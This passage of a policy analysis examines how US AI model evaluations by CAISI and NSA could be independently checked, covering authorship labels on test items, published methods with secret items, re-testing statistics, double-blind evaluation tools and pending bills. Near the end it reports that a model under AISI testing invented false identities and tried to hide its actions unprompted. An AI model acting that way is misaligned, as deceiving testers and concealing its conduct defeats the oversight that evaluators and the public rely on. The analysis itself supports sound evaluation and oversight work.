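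The standards themselves come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, which drafts technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The committee's work mostly covers subjects such as risk management, data quality and accuracy, where security agencies have no special knowledge.

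Industry is more likely to supply the missing expertise there. National standards bodies send the experts, but somebody has to pay for their time, and a large company can afford that more easily than a university or consumer group. Companies also know the most about how their systems work, so they can write requirements that suit their own products without acting in bad faith, much as NSA did with the product requirements it wrote for NIAP. Public funding for independent experts to attend would help, though it would need to continue for years.

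AISI may also become a supplier of standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 large economies, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A small country with no testers of its own could easily come to rely on AISI. It would then need to know whether GCHQ had written any part of the standards it was adopting.

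### Civilians with clearances

Only someone with a clearance can check classified content directly. In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about most of them. He proposes giving the work to NSA, but these gaps are an equally good reason to clear more civilian testers.

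The cleared outsiders who reviewed Skipjack in 1993 judged the cipher correctly, but they were short of time and their report did not cover the faulty escrow field. CAISI's cleared staff would need to see the scoring and the threshold as well as the test items, and they would need time to run the tests themselves.

The agency could still withhold a particular file from a cleared reviewer. A presidential order or a law could remove that discretion for an agreed list of civilian reviewers.

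Background investigations for reviewers can take months, and many good AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get an American clearance. Reviewers also can't explain in public what they found, though Lipner's idea of publishing an unclassified evaluation beside any secret one would partly solve this.

### Naming what the agency wrote

Recording who contributed what takes much less effort. After the Dual EC affair, NIST promised to acknowledge NSA's significant contributions to its standards. An evaluation body could go further by labelling each test item with its author, at least in its internal records.

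Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and NSA wrote 30 of them. A model solves 49 of the other 70 (70%) but only six of NSA's 30 (20%), so its overall score is 55%. CAISI would see only the overall score unless the tasks were labeled by author. Labels would let it see the gap and look for the reason. NSA's tasks might be harder, or they might have a scoring fault that marks correct solutions as wrong.

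Labels therefore help CAISI check the agency's tasks. They also make the tasks easier to replace, because CAISI could recalculate every model's score without them, but they don't protect CAISI's right to refuse them.

NSA could object that labels reveal its interests. If outsiders learned that it had written ten tasks about one make of router, they could guess which equipment it worried about or attacked. CAISI could avoid this by publishing only the share of tasks from each agency and showing the individual labels only to cleared staff.

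### A public method with secret items

A tester can keep its questions secret and still publish its method. The published method would cover how the tester chose the tasks, which tools the model may use, how many attempts the model gets, what counts as success and why the tester set the threshold where it did.

These choices can matter as much as the tasks. A model with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One honest tester could therefore rate the model as weak and another rate it as dangerous, and readers would need the published methods to understand why.

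AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, is some evidence that this is practical. Governments, companies and academics use it, so outsiders can examine how it runs a test even if they never see the questions. The Associated Press compared AI testing to car testing, in which the US government crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. But AI testers have more reason than car testers to hide the test items, because a car designed to pass a known crash test usually protects people, while a model that has learned the answers to a known test is only harder to measure.

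An agency that keeps its test items secret could still publish old ones after replacing them. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret items before it tests a model. If it later declassified the items, anyone could confirm that it had not changed or dropped any since publishing the hash.

The main drawback of a public method is that developers could train their models for the general kind of task. A detailed method might also reveal to an adversary what the government looks for. Outsiders can use a public method to check the rules but not the quality of the items, so somebody with a clearance still has to examine the items.

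### Testing the same models twice

A second body can test some of the same models with its own items and compare verdicts. This mainly addresses the test of replacement, but it also indirectly checks content the second body never sees.

Suppose the agency's verdict on whether a model crosses a danger threshold is wrong for 20% of models. Re-testing one randomly chosen model then has an 80% chance of finding no error, so re-testing *n* models has a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of finding at least one. This is 89% for ten models and 96% for 14.

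| Models re-tested | Agency wrong on 20% | Agency wrong on 20%, second tester notices half the errors | Agency wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 14 | 96% | 77% | 51% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 96% | 79% |

The first column of results rests on some generous assumptions:

- The second body chooses the models at random.
- An error on one model makes an error on another neither more nor less likely.
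- The second body's own verdicts are always right.
- It knows what the agency decided about each model.

The third assumption is certainly false in practice. If the second tester noticed only half the errors, it would need 30 re-tests instead of 14 to reach 96%. It would also raise false alarms. If it disagreed with 5% of correct verdicts, ten re-tests of an agency that had made no mistakes would produce at least one disagreement 40% of the time. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish who is wrong.

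The two bodies' errors may not be independent either. If both use the same test items or copy the same threshold, they will tend to make the same mistakes and so agree. If an agency wanted to misjudge one particular model out of 20, re-testing ten at random would have only an even chance of including it. The second body would do better to re-test the models that matter most, such as those that fell just below the threshold.

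Re-testing also takes time. AISI tested more than 30 models in about two years, so at that rate ten would take it roughly eight months.

The UK and Australia already have an arrangement that could provide a second tester. Their institutes agreed in May 2026 to share information on advanced models and research findings, and possibly to exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Sharing makes each institute better at testing but makes their results less independent, so they would do better to run their tests separately before comparing results.

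For American models, the harder problem is getting permission to test them. The September request to withhold models from AISI would have removed the best-equipped foreign tester before release, when its second opinion was most useful.

### Running a test that nobody can see

Some software lets outsiders run calculations on secret material without seeing it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes one such tool, PySyft. The aim was to evaluate AI systems even when national security or other reasons prevent the parties from sharing the data, models or benchmarks (Collins, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

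PySyft works roughly like this:

1. The owner loads the secret material onto a server and gives outsiders a description or a dummy version of it.
2. An outside researcher writes a program to answer a question about the real material.
3. The owner inspects the program and, if it approves, runs it.
4. The researcher receives the answer and nothing else.

The video site Dailymotion tried letting outside researchers study the effects of its recommendation algorithm without seeing the data on how strongly the algorithm recommended each video. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reported that this worked and avoided an extensive legal review.

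Testing a secret model with secret questions is harder, because each side has something to hide from the other. OpenMined ran an early pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic, using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. But Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own, so the pilot put no valuable model at risk. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* acknowledged that the practical feasibility of such methods "remains unproven".

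OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test, in which the evaluators did not get the model and the developer did not get the questions. OpenMined worked with Google and AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing. The questions came from unpublished sets that belong to Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons. OpenMined was reporting on its own product, but a large developer took part, which suggests that the idea can work outside a laboratory.

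These tools could help with re-testing by letting a foreign institute examine an American model without holding a copy, which would remove one objection to sharing. The tools would not have overcome the US government's request in September, because officials wanted to review the models first.

They also can't show whether a test is a good one. An enclave can prove that a certain program ran on certain data and produced a score of 60%, but not that the questions measure real hacking ability, that the author left nothing out or that 55% is a sensible threshold. CAISI could learn a little about the quality of NSA's sealed benchmark by testing models it already knows on it. If a model that fails nearly all of CAISI's own hacking tests scored well on NSA's, the sealed tasks would probably be too easy or contain a shortcut.

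But the owner decides which programs to run, so NSA could refuse even this. A result from a classified benchmark may itself be classified, and the software does not give anyone clearance to see it. NIST's statement mostly concerns intellectual property and privacy, and its examples of things to measure are effects on workers and productivity. There is no public sign that NSA plans to put its benchmark into such a system.

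### Putting CAISI into law

Even with all these remedies in place, the White House could still order CAISI to stop work or stop publishing. Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to do this, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice the current figure but less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

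Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter more than the money, because a body that can't hire enough experts will have to borrow them.

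Other bills would divide the work differently.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | CAISI, with a permanent legal basis | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers must publish information, manage severe risks and report incidents |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, for up to 60 days | Release generally depends on following NSA's recommendations |

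The third bill, Gottheimer's, would create the kind of dependence that NIST has mostly avoided in law. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, would write the regulations in coordination with NSA and others. NSA would examine the models, and its recommendations would normally bind developers. Commerce would be answerable for the rules but unable to check how they were applied. The FRONTIER Act would do more to make replacement possible, because it would create a market of outside reviewers, though developers might have some say in who reviews them.

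None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the House had not voted on any of the committee's AI bills, and that Obernolte thought a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill not passed by January will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the winners wanted to act on AI but had not decided how.

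A permanent legal basis would make CAISI harder to close, but it wouldn't necessarily let the centre publish results that the White House disliked, or stop a president from replacing its director. To protect the centre's freedom to refuse an agency's items or thresholds, the law would also have to give it a right to publish unclassified findings, give its director a fixed term, and state clearly that it need not adopt what an agency offers. Even that might not be enough, since NIST was legally free to reject NSA's advice on Dual EC but did not.

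### Would a stronger CAISI slow releases or duplicate work?

OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever runs it.

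The British experience gives that warning only limited support. AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, so it can delay a release only if the developer chooses to wait. The warning would apply more to a tester with legal power to block a model. It would also apply more to a tester with too few staff, because developers would have to queue, though more money would shorten that delay.

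In one recent test, AISI researchers watched a Mythos model invent false identities and try to hide what it had done, without being told to do either. They stopped the test after about an hour and said they had not seen such behaviour before. Critics also said in 2023 that AISI would duplicate the companies' own work. Anthropic might have found this behaviour itself, but a company has less reason than an outside tester to announce it.

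Some US officials made the opposite complaint, that the June order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. If only the security agencies did the testing, there would be less overlap, but the public would probably learn less. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI could share findings with outside researchers because it was a civilian body, and that such sharing was unlikely to continue under the security agencies.

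Some overlap is unavoidable if one tester is to check another. It takes up developers' staff time and costs the government money, and if the two testers set different thresholds, a company could be unsure which to follow. CAISI could limit the burden by re-testing only a sample of the models that NSA has assessed, including the borderline ones.
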